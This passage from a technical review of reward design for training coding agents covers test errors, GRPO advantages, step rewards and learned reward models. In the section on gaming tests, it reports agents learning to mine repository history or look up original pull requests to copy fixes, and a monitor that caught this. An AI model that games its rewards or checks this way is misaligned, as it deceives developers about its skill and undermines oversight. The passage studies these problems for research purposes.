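The effect appeared in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the smaller or the larger one, so model size doesn't explain the pattern. The share of rewards that the new tests corrected may explain it better. In SWE-Gym, the new tests caught only about a quarter of the confirmed wrong patches that passed during training, or about 7% of all passing patches. That is close to the 7% of rewards that went to wrong programs on MBPP. Both experiments therefore corrected few of the wrong rewards, and an improvement of a point or less would be easy to miss.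 In *Arctic-SWE*, by contrast, every task had tests known to accept a wrong patch. The project doesn't report how many wrong patches the stronger tests reject, but the share is probably much higher.

Training length may also matter. In the SWE-Gym study, the gap between audited and original tasks appeared only after about 40 steps, so a smaller effect from the new tests might take more than 80 to appear. On MBPP, however, additional runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models showed no growth in the influence of wrong programs, although a moderate increase could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

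A late decline doesn't prove that the tests are faulty, either. When the Arctic-SWE team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its filtered tasks, the model lost 8.6 points in the 200 steps after its peak. It had started to fail tasks it had mastered and was no longer training on. A 9-billion-parameter model lost only 2.8 points.

The benchmarks can also fail to show an improvement, because their own tests accept wrong patches. Suppose a model scores 60%, with 53% of its patches correct and another 7% wrong but passing. If better training turned 3 of those 7 points into correct patches, the score would still be 60%. This is a serious problem for the SWE-Gym result, since the purpose of the new tests is to make wrong patches that pass rarer. It doesn't explain the gain in Arctic-SWE, where the score rose on the ordinary tests. Scoring the trained models with the stronger tests that SWE-ABS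 and PROBE produced for SWE-bench Verified would show more clearly whether the models improved.

### Whether models learn to game the tests

An undeserved reward might teach a model to look for weaknesses in tests, as well as reinforcing one wrong solution. If so, undeserved rewards should become more common as training goes on. On MBPP, they made up 14.5% of all rewards in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The pattern was similar in the SWE-Gym runs, where the new tests rejected about 19% of the passing patches on the affected tasks throughout training.

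*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* argues that weak tests select for mistakes a model already makes. On 11 problems, trained models often earned rewards for the same wrong output, and untrained models already produced those outputs. On 9 of the 11, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' programs that passed only the weak tests as it was after training. On the problem with the most wrong passes, the 55 programs confirmed as wrong were all different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. A search for known signs of cheating found none.

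These were small models writing short programs, with little opportunity to cheat. Evidence of learned cheating is much stronger for agents, which can search the repository and sometimes the internet. In one *Arctic-SWE* run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the repositories still contained their later history, including the developers' fix. The share of attempts in which the model used a command that could reveal this history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Better tests would not have prevented this, because a copied fix passes any fair test. To stop it, the team deleted the later history and blocked network access.

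The Qwen team had taken similar precautions, but its model still found ways to look up solutions. For *The Verification Horizon*, the team built a monitor that checks the full record of each attempt for suspicious steps, such as searching for the original pull request. Averaged over three benchmarks, a model trained without the monitor passed in 68.8% of attempts, but the monitor flagged many of those passes. When the team penalised flagged behaviour during training, flagged passes fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, and unflagged passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

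The total pass rate fell to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheats. The rise in unflagged passes probably overstates the improvement in skill, because the measure counts every flagged attempt as a failure and the second model had trained to avoid being flagged.

Learning to cheat may also affect how a model behaves outside coding tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic as evidence that a model that learns to exploit its rewards can become broadly misaligned, meaning that in other situations, too, it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The wrong MBPP programs look like honest attempts, so rewarding them may not have that effect, but the MBPP experiment did not test for it.

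## Patches that receive the same reward

Even when a task's tests judge every patch correctly, a pass-or-fail reward gives the same score to all correct patches, whether neat or clumsy, and to all failures, whether the agent was one line short of a fix or never edited a file. If every attempt in a group gets the same result, the model learns nothing from that group. If some pass and some fail, it learns only to favor the passing attempts over the failing ones.

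### When every attempt passes or every attempt fails

How often a group gets equal rewards depends on the pass rate. If each of eight attempts passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all eight get the same reward is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts needed to get at least one pass and one failure on the same task as 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1, where *p* is the pass rate. The last column of the table uses this formula. The average is smallest at a pass rate of 50% and rises quickly as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%.

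| Pass rate | Groups of eight with equal rewards | Average attempts until there is a pass and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 10 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 20 |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 100 |

In Zhang and colleagues' runs on the original SWE-Gym tasks, all eight attempts in a group received the same reward in 38% of groups. All eight failed in about 21% of groups, partly because of faulty tests, and all eight passed in about 18%.

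The average reward in these runs was 52%. If every task had had that pass rate, fewer than 1% of the groups would have had the same reward for every patch. The formula gives the actual share at a pass rate of about 11% or 89%. Many tasks must therefore have been very easy or very hard for the model, even though the team had limited such tasks when choosing the sample.

At a 10% pass rate, increasing the group size from eight attempts to 16 reduces the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward from 43% to 19%, but each group takes twice as much compute.

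### Replacing equal groups

*DAPO* (2025) describes a widely used remedy called dynamic sampling. The training program samples more tasks than it needs, drops every task on which all attempts passed or all failed, and continues until the batch is full. The model always solves more of the tasks as training proceeds, so without this step fewer tasks would contribute to each update and the updates would become noisier. With dynamic sampling, the model reached the same performance in fewer steps.

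Those step counts leave out the extra sampling, though. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* notes that the number of sampling steps can be several times the number of learning steps. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) measured the effect on a much quicker task, rating image quality. About 16% of its groups had equal rewards. Replacing them took 1.87 times as many attempts and lengthened training by about 40%. The results improved slightly, but the team went back to plain GRPO because it couldn't spare the extra time. Coding agents have more groups with equal rewards, at least on SWE-Gym, and each attempt takes far longer.

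Dynamic sampling also changes which tasks the model learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling favours tasks of middling difficulty, because easy and hard tasks are the most likely to produce groups of attempts that all receive the same reward. It drops a task with a 5% pass rate about two times out of three. Reinforce-Ada instead adapts the number of attempts to each task, so that hard tasks are more likely to produce a success.

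*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that stores correct answers from earlier in training. If every new attempt at a task fails, the method replaces one of them with a stored answer. This doesn't help with a task the model has never solved.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that training can also compare each attempt with a fixed number instead of the group's average. If that number were 0.5 and all eight attempts in a group failed, training would push the model away from all of them but wouldn't indicate what it should do instead.

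*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that on hard tasks, dynamic sampling teaches the model to avoid its wrong answers more than to repeat its rare correct ones. At a 5% pass rate, 70% of failures in groups of eight are in all-fail groups, where they get no penalty. Dropping those groups more than triples the average penalty for a failure, while the average advantage of a pass hardly changes. This objection seems weaker than it sounds, because dropping a group doesn't change the advantages in the other groups, which still add up to zero within each group.

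*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trains coding agents, drops groups of patches that all received the same reward but returns their tasks to the pool, giving hard tasks more retries than easy ones. As the model improves, it may solve tasks it couldn't solve before. As a side effect, hard tasks made up a growing share of the training data, which lengthened the attempts.

More gradient-carrying groups don't guarantee a better model, either, as the SWE-Gym runs without never-solved tasks showed.

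### Unequal attempts in a mixed group

Suppose a task has four fail-to-pass tests and 96 pass-to-pass tests, and the model makes four attempts:

- Attempt A finds the faulty function and corrects it in 10 steps.
- Attempt B takes 60 steps. It breaks another feature and later repairs it, then works around the bug in three places instead of correcting the function they share.
- Attempt C finds the faulty function, but its patch fixes only three of the four failing tests.
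- Attempt D reads a few unrelated files and stops without editing anything.

A and B pass, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. A and B each get an advantage of +1, and C and D each get −1. The update reinforces B's workaround as much as A's proper fix and discourages C's near miss as much as D's lack of effort.

Every step in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage, so the step in which B broke a feature gets +1 and the step in which C found the faulty function gets −1. Long attempts can also count for more. The training objective in *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds up all the steps without dividing by their number, so B's 60 steps would together have six times the weight of A's 10.

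Some of these mistakes average out. Finding the faulty function makes a pass more likely, so over many groups that step occurs more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, and the model gradually learns it. The model can't learn to prefer A's patch to B's this way, because both pass every time.

It can't discourage harmless but unnecessary steps either. Han and colleagues warn that attempts may therefore grow longer during training. When Cui and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.6% to 58.2%, but its average number of turns per task also rose, from 80 to 114. (It wrote fewer tokens in total, so the turns became shorter.)

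Test results can expose some of this waste. Cui and colleagues reduce the reward when an attempt passes but runs into the limit on its length. If all the tests already passed at step 50 and the agent carried on until step 200, it gets 50/200, or 0.25. Preferring A's patch to B's requires a judgement about the code itself, which could come from a learned score like the one in *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025). Posterior-GRPO, a method that Masud and colleagues describe, uses a learned score only after the tests pass, so a high score can't make up for a failure.

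### Counting the tests that pass

An obvious way to separate C from D is partial credit, which rewards each attempt for the share of tests it passes. In the example, it has this effect:

| Attempt | Reward for passing all tests | Advantage | Share of tests passed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.00 | 100% | +0.76 |
| B | 1 | +1.00 | 100% | +0.76 |
| C | 0 | −1.00 | 99% | +0.15 |
| D | 0 | −1.00 | 96% | −1.68 |

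C now ranks above D, as it should. But C's advantage is positive, so the update increases the probability of a patch that doesn't fix the bug. A and B still tie because both pass all the tests.

D leaves the code unchanged but gets 96%, because untouched code already passes the pass-to-pass tests. In a task with SWE-Gym's average numbers of tests, 10 fail-to-pass tests out of 761, untouched code would get 98.7%. The high starting score is harmless in the table because GRPO cancels it out. Counting only the four fail-to-pass tests would give exactly the same advantages.

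The problem appears when attempts break tests that were passing. If C had fixed all four failing tests but broken six others, it would pass 94% of the tests and rank below D. On a hard task where every other attempt breaks a test and fixes none, the attempt that doesn't change the code would get the highest advantage. A model trained on enough such tasks could learn to leave the code unchanged.

Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how small a difference in reward is. If all eight attempts fail but one passes one more test than each of the other seven, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to solve the task. Partial credit can therefore provide a learning signal when every attempt fails, but that signal may depend on one trivial test.

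Passing some tests represents more progress towards a fix than passing others. In the Pylint task described earlier, an agent could pass the tests that never use `get_annotation` by adding an empty function with that name, but the diagrams would still ignore type hints. Most SWE-bench tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so a patch can't pass some of those tests and fail others.

Giving harder tests more weight reduces the first problem. Cui and colleagues mention VeRPO, a method for self-contained programs that rewards passing individual tests and adjusts for their difficulty. Suppose seven of eight attempts pass nine easy tests and only one attempt passes the tenth. If each test's weight is the share of attempts that fail it, the easy tests have a weight of 1/8 each and the hard one has 7/8. The nine easy tests then provide 56% of the full reward, compared with 90% with equal weights.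 However, the weights don't show whether a hard test checks the main bug or a rare special case.

Many designs always score a complete fix above a partial one. Mohsin and colleagues give a correct patch 3 points, and all their other rewards and penalties together can differ by at most 2.6 points between attempts, so a failure always scores below a success. As they point out, this doesn't determine the sign of the advantage, so the best of several failures may still get a positive advantage, as C did.

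A model may also make progress on individual tests without completing more tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks, the model trained by Mohsin and colleagues improved on partial-credit measures but still solved none of the tasks completely.

### Rewards for individual steps

Partial credit for the final patch still gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. The same is true of SWE-TRACE, although Han and colleagues call its scorer a process reward model, a name that usually refers to a model that scores individual steps. One model writes a checklist for each task, such as which functions the agent should change and whether it avoids repeating itself. Another model scores the finished attempt against the checklist, from 0 to 1. If *s* is this score and γ is a number between 0.5 and 1, the reward is

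$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the attempt fails the tests} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

With γ = 0.75, for example, failures get between 0 and 0.25 and passes between 0.75 and 1. The score breaks ties without putting a failure ahead of a pass. Compared with training on test results alone, training with this score raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per task.

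Mohsin and colleagues give finer credit within an attempt only for writing tests. An assertion that catches wrong patches can earn a bonus, but every token in the patch itself receives the same advantage.

Cui and colleagues give each step its own credit, most of it based on the tests. Whenever the agent changes the code, a second copy of the environment repeats the change and runs the tests. This happens about four times per attempt and adds only about two seconds, because the tests run while the agent continues working. The state of the code then gets the score

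$$\Phi = (\text{share of fail-to-pass tests fixed}) - 0.1\,[\text{if any pass-to-pass test fails}] - 0.5\,(\text{share of pass-to-pass tests that fail})$$

Untouched code scores 0 and a complete fix scores 1. A patch that fixes all four failing tests in the example but breaks six of the other 96 scores 0.87, well above untouched code.

A step earns 0.2 times the change it makes to this score. Breaking a feature and then repairing it earns nothing overall, because the penalty and the reward cancel out. The agent also earns a little for finding and opening relevant files, such as those the gold patch changes. This slightly favours fixing the bug where the developers did. Earlier steps receive a small part of what later steps earn, since a successful edit often depends on finding the right code first.

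The method adds these amounts to an advantage based on the final test result. This advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the other attempts, so in the example it is +0.67 for A and B and −0.67 for C and D. C's edit fixed three of the four failing tests, so it gets an extra 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, which raises its advantage to −0.52. The update still discourages the edit, but less than it discourages D's steps.

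The correction matters more on hard tasks. If only one of 16 attempts passes, each failed attempt starts at −0.07, so an edit like C's would end up at +0.08, and the update would make such edits more likely.

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 tasks from SWE-rebench V2 with different rewards. The table's score for whole attempts is their own version of SWE-TRACE with a different scoring model. The last four rows use the same settings apart from the reward.

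| Training reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (original version) | Turns per task on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 53.6% | 30.8% | 80 |
| Test result, with GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 114 |
| Test result and a score for the whole attempt | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117 |
| Test result, without step rewards | 59.4% | 34.7% | 116 |
| Test result and step rewards for files | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96 |
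| Test result and step rewards for tests | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87 |
| Test result and both step rewards | 63.8% | 39.3% | 82 |

The step rewards added 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, and prevented most of the growth in the number of turns. The score for whole attempts gained 2.3 and 2.7 points over GRPO, close to the gains Han and colleagues report, but didn't shorten the attempts.

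Extra rewards don't always help. A method that rewarded well-formed tool calls and the choice of certain tools did about as well as GRPO. GiGPO, which compares steps taken from the same state in different attempts, also did about as well, probably because two attempts at a software task seldom reach the same state. Even SWE-MILE's own step rewards lowered scores when the team gave them too much weight, especially the rewards for tests.

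The size of the improvement is uncertain. Cui and colleagues give one score per method, from the best of the checkpoints saved every five steps, and don't report how much scores vary between repeated runs. In the SWE-Gym study, runs on the same tasks differed by nearly as much as the whole gain. The rise in scores on both benchmarks is more convincing, as is the finding that each kind of step reward helped on its own.

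The experiment also did not test whether step rewards can make all-fail groups useful. The team dropped equal groups before calculating advantages, so the model never learned from a task on which all 16 attempts failed, even if some came close.

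## Reward models that judge patches without running tests

A reward model is a model trained to score another model's work. Researchers call it execution-free if it scores a patch without running tests. Such a model can distinguish between patches that get the same test result and judge patches for issues that have no tests. It is also quick. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that takes less than a second per patch, whereas the tests in SWE-bench Verified take nearly a minute on average.

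### How SWE-RM turns an attempt into a reward

Shum and colleagues compared such a model directly with test rewards for training coding agents. Their reward model, SWE-RM, works as follows:

1. After an attempt, SWE-RM receives the whole trajectory, including the issue, the agent's commands and their output, and the final patch.
2. A prompt asks whether the agent resolved the issue, and SWE-RM has to answer YES or NO.
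3. A program reads off the probability that SWE-RM gives to each answer and computes the score *s* = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)). If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the score is 0.75.
4. The training program adds the score to a reward based on the tests:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the patch passes the tests} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent did not finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

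A pass earns between 1 and 2 and a failure at most 1, so a failure can never rank above a pass. Within those limits, an accurate score can partly correct the tests' mistakes. Suppose a group has three correct patches and one wrong one, and the tests reject one of the correct patches and accept the wrong one:

| Patch | Score | Advantage with tests alone | Combined reward | Advantage with the combined reward |
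|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passes | 0.9 | +0.58 | 1.9 | +0.99 |
| Correct, passes | 0.9 | +0.58 | 1.9 | +0.99 |
| Wrong, passes | 0.1 | +0.58 | 1.1 | −0.77 |
| Correct, fails | 0.9 | −1.73 | 0.9 | −1.21 |

With the combined reward, the update discourages the wrong patch instead of reinforcing it. The rejected correct patch still gets the lowest advantage, but its penalty is smaller. If SWE-RM made the same mistake as the tests and scored the wrong patch 0.9, all four advantages would be the same as with tests alone.

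### AUC and calibration

A common way to evaluate a reward model is to have an agent attempt each task many times and let the reward model pick one attempt. One Qwen model solved 51.6% of SWE-bench Verified in single attempts and 62.0% when SWE-RM picked one of 32 attempts at each task.

However, Shum and colleagues found that a reward model that picks good attempts isn't necessarily a good training reward. They compared two early reward models, A and B, which improved results by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to pick among attempts. When each was used as the reward in reinforcement learning, A led to steady improvement, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

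The team explains the difference with two other measures. The first is AUC (the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The second is expected calibration error, or ECE, which measures whether the scores match actual success rates. To calculate it, the team sorts *n* attempts into ten bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its attempts that succeeded:

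$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{average score}(B_m)\bigr|$$

|*B*ₘ| is the number of attempts in bin *m*. If the attempts in a bin have an average score of 0.9 but succeed only 60% of the time, the bin has a gap of 0.3, which is weighted in proportion to the bin's size.

Model A had an AUC 0.095 higher than B's, and about a third of B's calibration error. AUC matters for GRPO because GRPO uses every score in the group, whereas picking the best attempt uses only the top score. A reward model that often misranks the attempts below the top one will therefore often push training in the wrong direction.

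The argument for calibration is weaker. Shum and colleagues derive it for a simple update that multiplies each attempt by its raw score, but GRPO first subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If a reward model halved every score, or lowered every score by 0.1, its calibration would be worse, but GRPO would compute the same advantages when training on the scores alone.

Some calibration error is probably of this harmless kind. Training reward models on eight failed attempts for every successful one, instead of one failed attempt for every two successful ones, raised ECE from 0.080 to 0.349 but lowered AUC only from 0.805 to 0.778. A model trained mostly on failures may simply give every patch a lower score. Calibration matters more in the combined reward, because the spread of the scores determines how much weight they have relative to the test result. Errors that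 affect some patches more than others do harm whether the scores are used alone or combined with test results.

A and B each learned from 20,000 trajectories, but B's came from a single task collection and included a much larger share of failures. Comparing the two therefore can't show which of these differences caused the collapse.

A good ECE and AUC don't guarantee a useful reward, either. Suppose an agent solves an easy task 90% of the time and a hard task 10% of the time, and a reward model gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one. With equal numbers of attempts at each, the model's ECE is 0 and its AUC is 0.90. But GRPO would learn nothing from these scores, because all attempts at the same task get the same score. Shum and colleagues calculate AUC over all 16,000 attempts at the benchmark's 500 tasks, so some of it may reflect higher scores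 for easier tasks. Testing how well the model picks the best attempt is a useful additional check because it compares attempts at the same task.

### Training with tests, scores or both

Shum and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, with 16 attempts per task. They used a variant of GRPO that calculates advantages in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for the one trained with tests alone. The table gives the results on four other benchmarks:

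| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated reward model alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone on these four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it led to faster progress than the combined reward at first, but weaker results later. Shum and colleagues suggest that inaccurate scores limited its results.

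The benefit of combining the two is uncertain, because the team reports no repeated training runs and gave each trained agent one attempt per task. The 3-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks out of 500, and some repeated runs in the SWE-Gym study differed by more than that. One lucky training run could also explain why the combined reward did better on all five benchmarks, because the same trained agents were tested on all of them.

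The poorly calibrated reward model did so much worse that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. Shum and colleagues describe the model as about as good as SWE-RM at picking attempts, but its AUC was also lower. It was trained on only 5,000 trajectories, all from SWE-rebench, whereas SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 from several collections.

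### Labels that come from tests

SWE-RM scores patches without running tests, but the labels it was trained on came from tests. Shum and colleagues had agents make more than 400,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, and kept about 100,000. They labelled each attempt YES or NO according to the task's fail-to-pass tests. They don't mention pass-to-pass tests, so a patch that fixes the issue but breaks another feature may have been labelled YES.

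The labels therefore contain the tests' errors, as Shum and colleagues acknowledge. They removed tasks that no attempt had solved, and they expect a large and varied dataset to average out the remaining errors. But the SWE-Gym study showed that removing unsolved tasks leaves many faulty ones in place.

The remaining errors average out only if they have nothing in common. If one task's tests require a private method name, SWE-RM can't learn a general rule from that, so it may still give a high score to a correct patch that the tests wrongly reject. But if the tests for many tasks accept patches that fix only the reported case, SWE-RM learns from the labels to accept such patches, and it could then do so even on tasks whose own tests would reject them.

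In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that label quality matters. They trained two reward models for self-contained programs, one on programs labelled by verified tests, mostly from programming contests, and the other on programs labelled by synthetic tests. They then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on a third collection of problems. The model trained with the synthetic-test reward model solved 11.6% of Codeforces problems, compared with 16.0% for the model trained with the other, and it also did worse on two other benchmarks. However, the two reward models had also learned from different problems, so label errors may explain only part of the gap.

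The published measures of accuracy have the same weakness. SWE-RM's AUC on SWE-bench Verified measures how well its scores agree with the benchmark's tests. If 15% of the patches that pass were wrong and 5% of those that fail were correct, a judge that never made a mistake would have an AUC of only 0.90, while a judge that always agreed with the tests, even when they were wrong, would have an AUC of 1. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work.

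SWE-RM's AUC is about 0.77 to 0.78 on attempts by two Qwen models. If the tests had error rates like those in the example, their mistakes couldn't explain all of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1, so SWE-RM must also make many mistakes.

### When small differences decide the update

Adding a score to the reward breaks ties, but it can also turn meaningless differences into strong training signals. Suppose four patches all pass the tests and SWE-RM scores them 0.90, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.90. Their rewards are 1.90, 1.88, 1.92 and 1.90, with a mean of 1.90 and a standard deviation of 0.0141, which gives these advantages:

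| Score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.90 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 1.88 | −1.41 |
| 0.92 | 1.92 | +1.41 |
| 0.90 | 1.90 | 0 |

Scores of 0.50, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.50 would give the same advantages, although they indicate a far stronger preference. With tests alone, all four advantages would be zero.

The same differences in score would have little effect in a group with both passing and failing patches. If four more patches failed the tests and each scored 0.10, the four passing patches would get advantages between +0.98 and +1.02. The large gap between passes and failures raises the standard deviation, so dividing by it leaves only small differences among the passing patches.

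The problem is therefore limited to groups in which every attempt has the same test result, but such groups were common in the SWE-Gym runs. With a combined reward, the reward model alone would determine what the agent learns from them.

This could help if a proper fix scores higher than a clumsy workaround. It could also help when the tests reject every correct patch, because the score might still separate correct patches from wrong ones. But a difference of 0.04 is weak evidence of either, because SWE-RM's scores differ from actual success rates by about 0.05 on average, even on the benchmark used to evaluate it.

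Random differences of this size would average out over many groups, but a consistent preference would not. For example, if SWE-RM gave slightly higher scores to attempts that end with a confident summary, training could strongly reinforce confident summaries whenever all the patches in a group pass.

A simple remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example would then be 0, −0.02, +0.02 and 0. Developers could also ignore score differences below some minimum, or continue to drop groups with equal test results, although that would lose much of the benefit of the score. Shum and colleagues divide by the standard deviation and don't compare these alternatives.

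### Reward models that compare patches

Two other reward models, R4P and CodeScaler, also learn from test results, but they learn by comparing solutions to the same task.

R4P, a model by Xu and colleagues, reads an issue and four patches, reasons about them in writing and lists the ones it judges correct. It doesn't see the agents' trajectories. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on SWE-Gym patches written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reward was the share of patches in the group that it judged correctly, and test results determined which patches counted as correct.

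Comparing patches helps because models tend to accept too many wrong patches when they see each one alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 76% of wrong patches when it judged them one at a time, but only 34% when it judged four together. However, it also rejected 27% of correct patches when judging four together, up from 2%. When two patches change the same lines differently, the difference can draw attention to a subtle bug. When they change different parts of the code, the judge sees code in each that the other leaves out.

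R4P's verdicts matched the tests on 72.2% of 1,340 SWE-bench Verified patches. If half of those patches passed the tests, as Xu and colleagues intended, that accuracy corresponds to a *J* (the rate at which R4P passes correct patches minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones) of about 0.44. Random errors at that rate would slow training but not reverse it, but R4P's errors don't seem to be random. When the team ran it 32 times on the same patches, 88.8% of them got the same verdict every time. The team treats this consistency as an advantage, but it also means that if R4P passes a wrong patch once, it will usually pass it again.

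The team then trained Mini-SE, a simple agent that can search and edit code but not run it, with R4P as its only reward. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10 points to 26.2%, and reached 32.8% when R4P picked the best of 16 patches. Test accuracy rose along with the reward over 300 steps, so there was no sign that the agent had learned to exploit R4P's errors. But the main experiments didn't include a version of Mini-SE trained on test rewards, so they don't show which reward is better. Xu and colleagues warn that R4P stays fixed while the agent changes, so its judgments may become less reliable in longer runs.

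CodeScaler scores self-contained programs. Zhu and colleagues trained it on pairs of programs for the same problem, one that passes every test and one that fails at least one. If the two programs score *r*₊ and *r*₋, the probability that the passing one is better is modelled as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_+ - r_-)}}$$

Only the difference between scores matters, so a score isn't the probability that a program is correct. In one check, correct programs scored 10.9 on average and wrong ones 3.8. CodeScaler still worked well as the only reward in GRPO, which supports the view that the size of raw scores matters little when training uses the scores alone.

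Training with CodeScaler even worked better than training with test rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.6% with CodeScaler and 37.0% with test rewards, while a 14-billion-parameter model scored 43.4% and 39.1%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to finer-grained scores. CodeScaler had learned from test results on the same collection of problems, but it also beat test rewards by 0.6 to 2.2 points on two other collections. The team reports only one result for each combination of model and reward.

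Other reward models did worse than tests in the same comparison. The 8-billion-parameter model reached only 29.3% when trained with SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model. In a run on a larger set of problems, training with SkyworkRM collapsed as the model's answers became extremely long. CodeScaler is stable partly because it gives zero reward to code with invalid syntax. Without this check, a reward model may give a high score to code that looks plausible but can't run.

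### Judging by a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading. A general-purpose language model can apply one without being trained on test results, so it doesn't directly inherit the errors in those results.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric to choose an agent's steps while collecting examples for it to imitate. At each step, the agent proposed three or five actions, and a judge model scored them on four human-written criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning, and avoiding errors. The agent then took the highest-scoring action. In another version, the judge compared segments of five or seven steps.

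Huang and colleagues kept a trajectory only if its patch passed the tests, so the rubric supplemented the tests. A 36-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 500 trajectories chosen by tests alone solved 36.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding the rubric raised this to between 39.3% and 42.6%, depending on the version. The judge was also given the gold patch, which made progress easier to recognise but may have biased its scores towards the developers' approach. The team leaves reinforcement learning with these scores to future work.

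In SWE-TRACE, Han and colleagues use rubrics, written as checklists, for part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Some criteria name the files or functions that the agent should change, so a correct fix somewhere else could lose points.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model to write a rubric for each task, but without access to the gold patch or the hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes about 20 criteria with weights from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then decides whether a patch meets each one, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-5 sees only the final patch, not the trajectory, because earlier work had found that an agent's written reasoning can sway a judge. SWE-RM, which reads the whole trajectory, may be easier to sway.

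The team tested these rubrics only for choosing among 16 attempts. One 30-billion-parameter agent solved 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified when attempts were chosen at random, 49.0% when they were chosen using tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 54.2% when they were chosen using the rubrics. Perfect choices would have solved 65.6%.

Rubrics can also find faults that the developers' tests miss. In matplotlib-26291, saving a figure crashes because the code receives no renderer, the object that draws the figure. One agent's patch returns an empty box whenever the renderer is missing. The patch passes the tests but scores low on the rubric.

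However, a rubric can be too specific and give a correct patch a low score, much as a strict unit test can reject one. GPT-5 reviewed passing patches with low scores in a sample of 100 tasks, using the gold patches and tests as a reference. It judged 54% of the unmet criteria to be substantive, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% had problems such as demanding one particular fix or repeating another criterion. Even the developers' own patches met only 82% of the weighted criteria on average, partly because some rubrics were too specific about where to make the change.

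Raghavendra and colleagues have not used their rubrics as a training reward, and they expect reward hacking to be one of the difficulties of doing so. An agent can't adapt to the judge when the rubrics are only used to choose among 16 finished patches, but in training it could learn over thousands of attempts to write patches that meet the criteria without fixing the bug.
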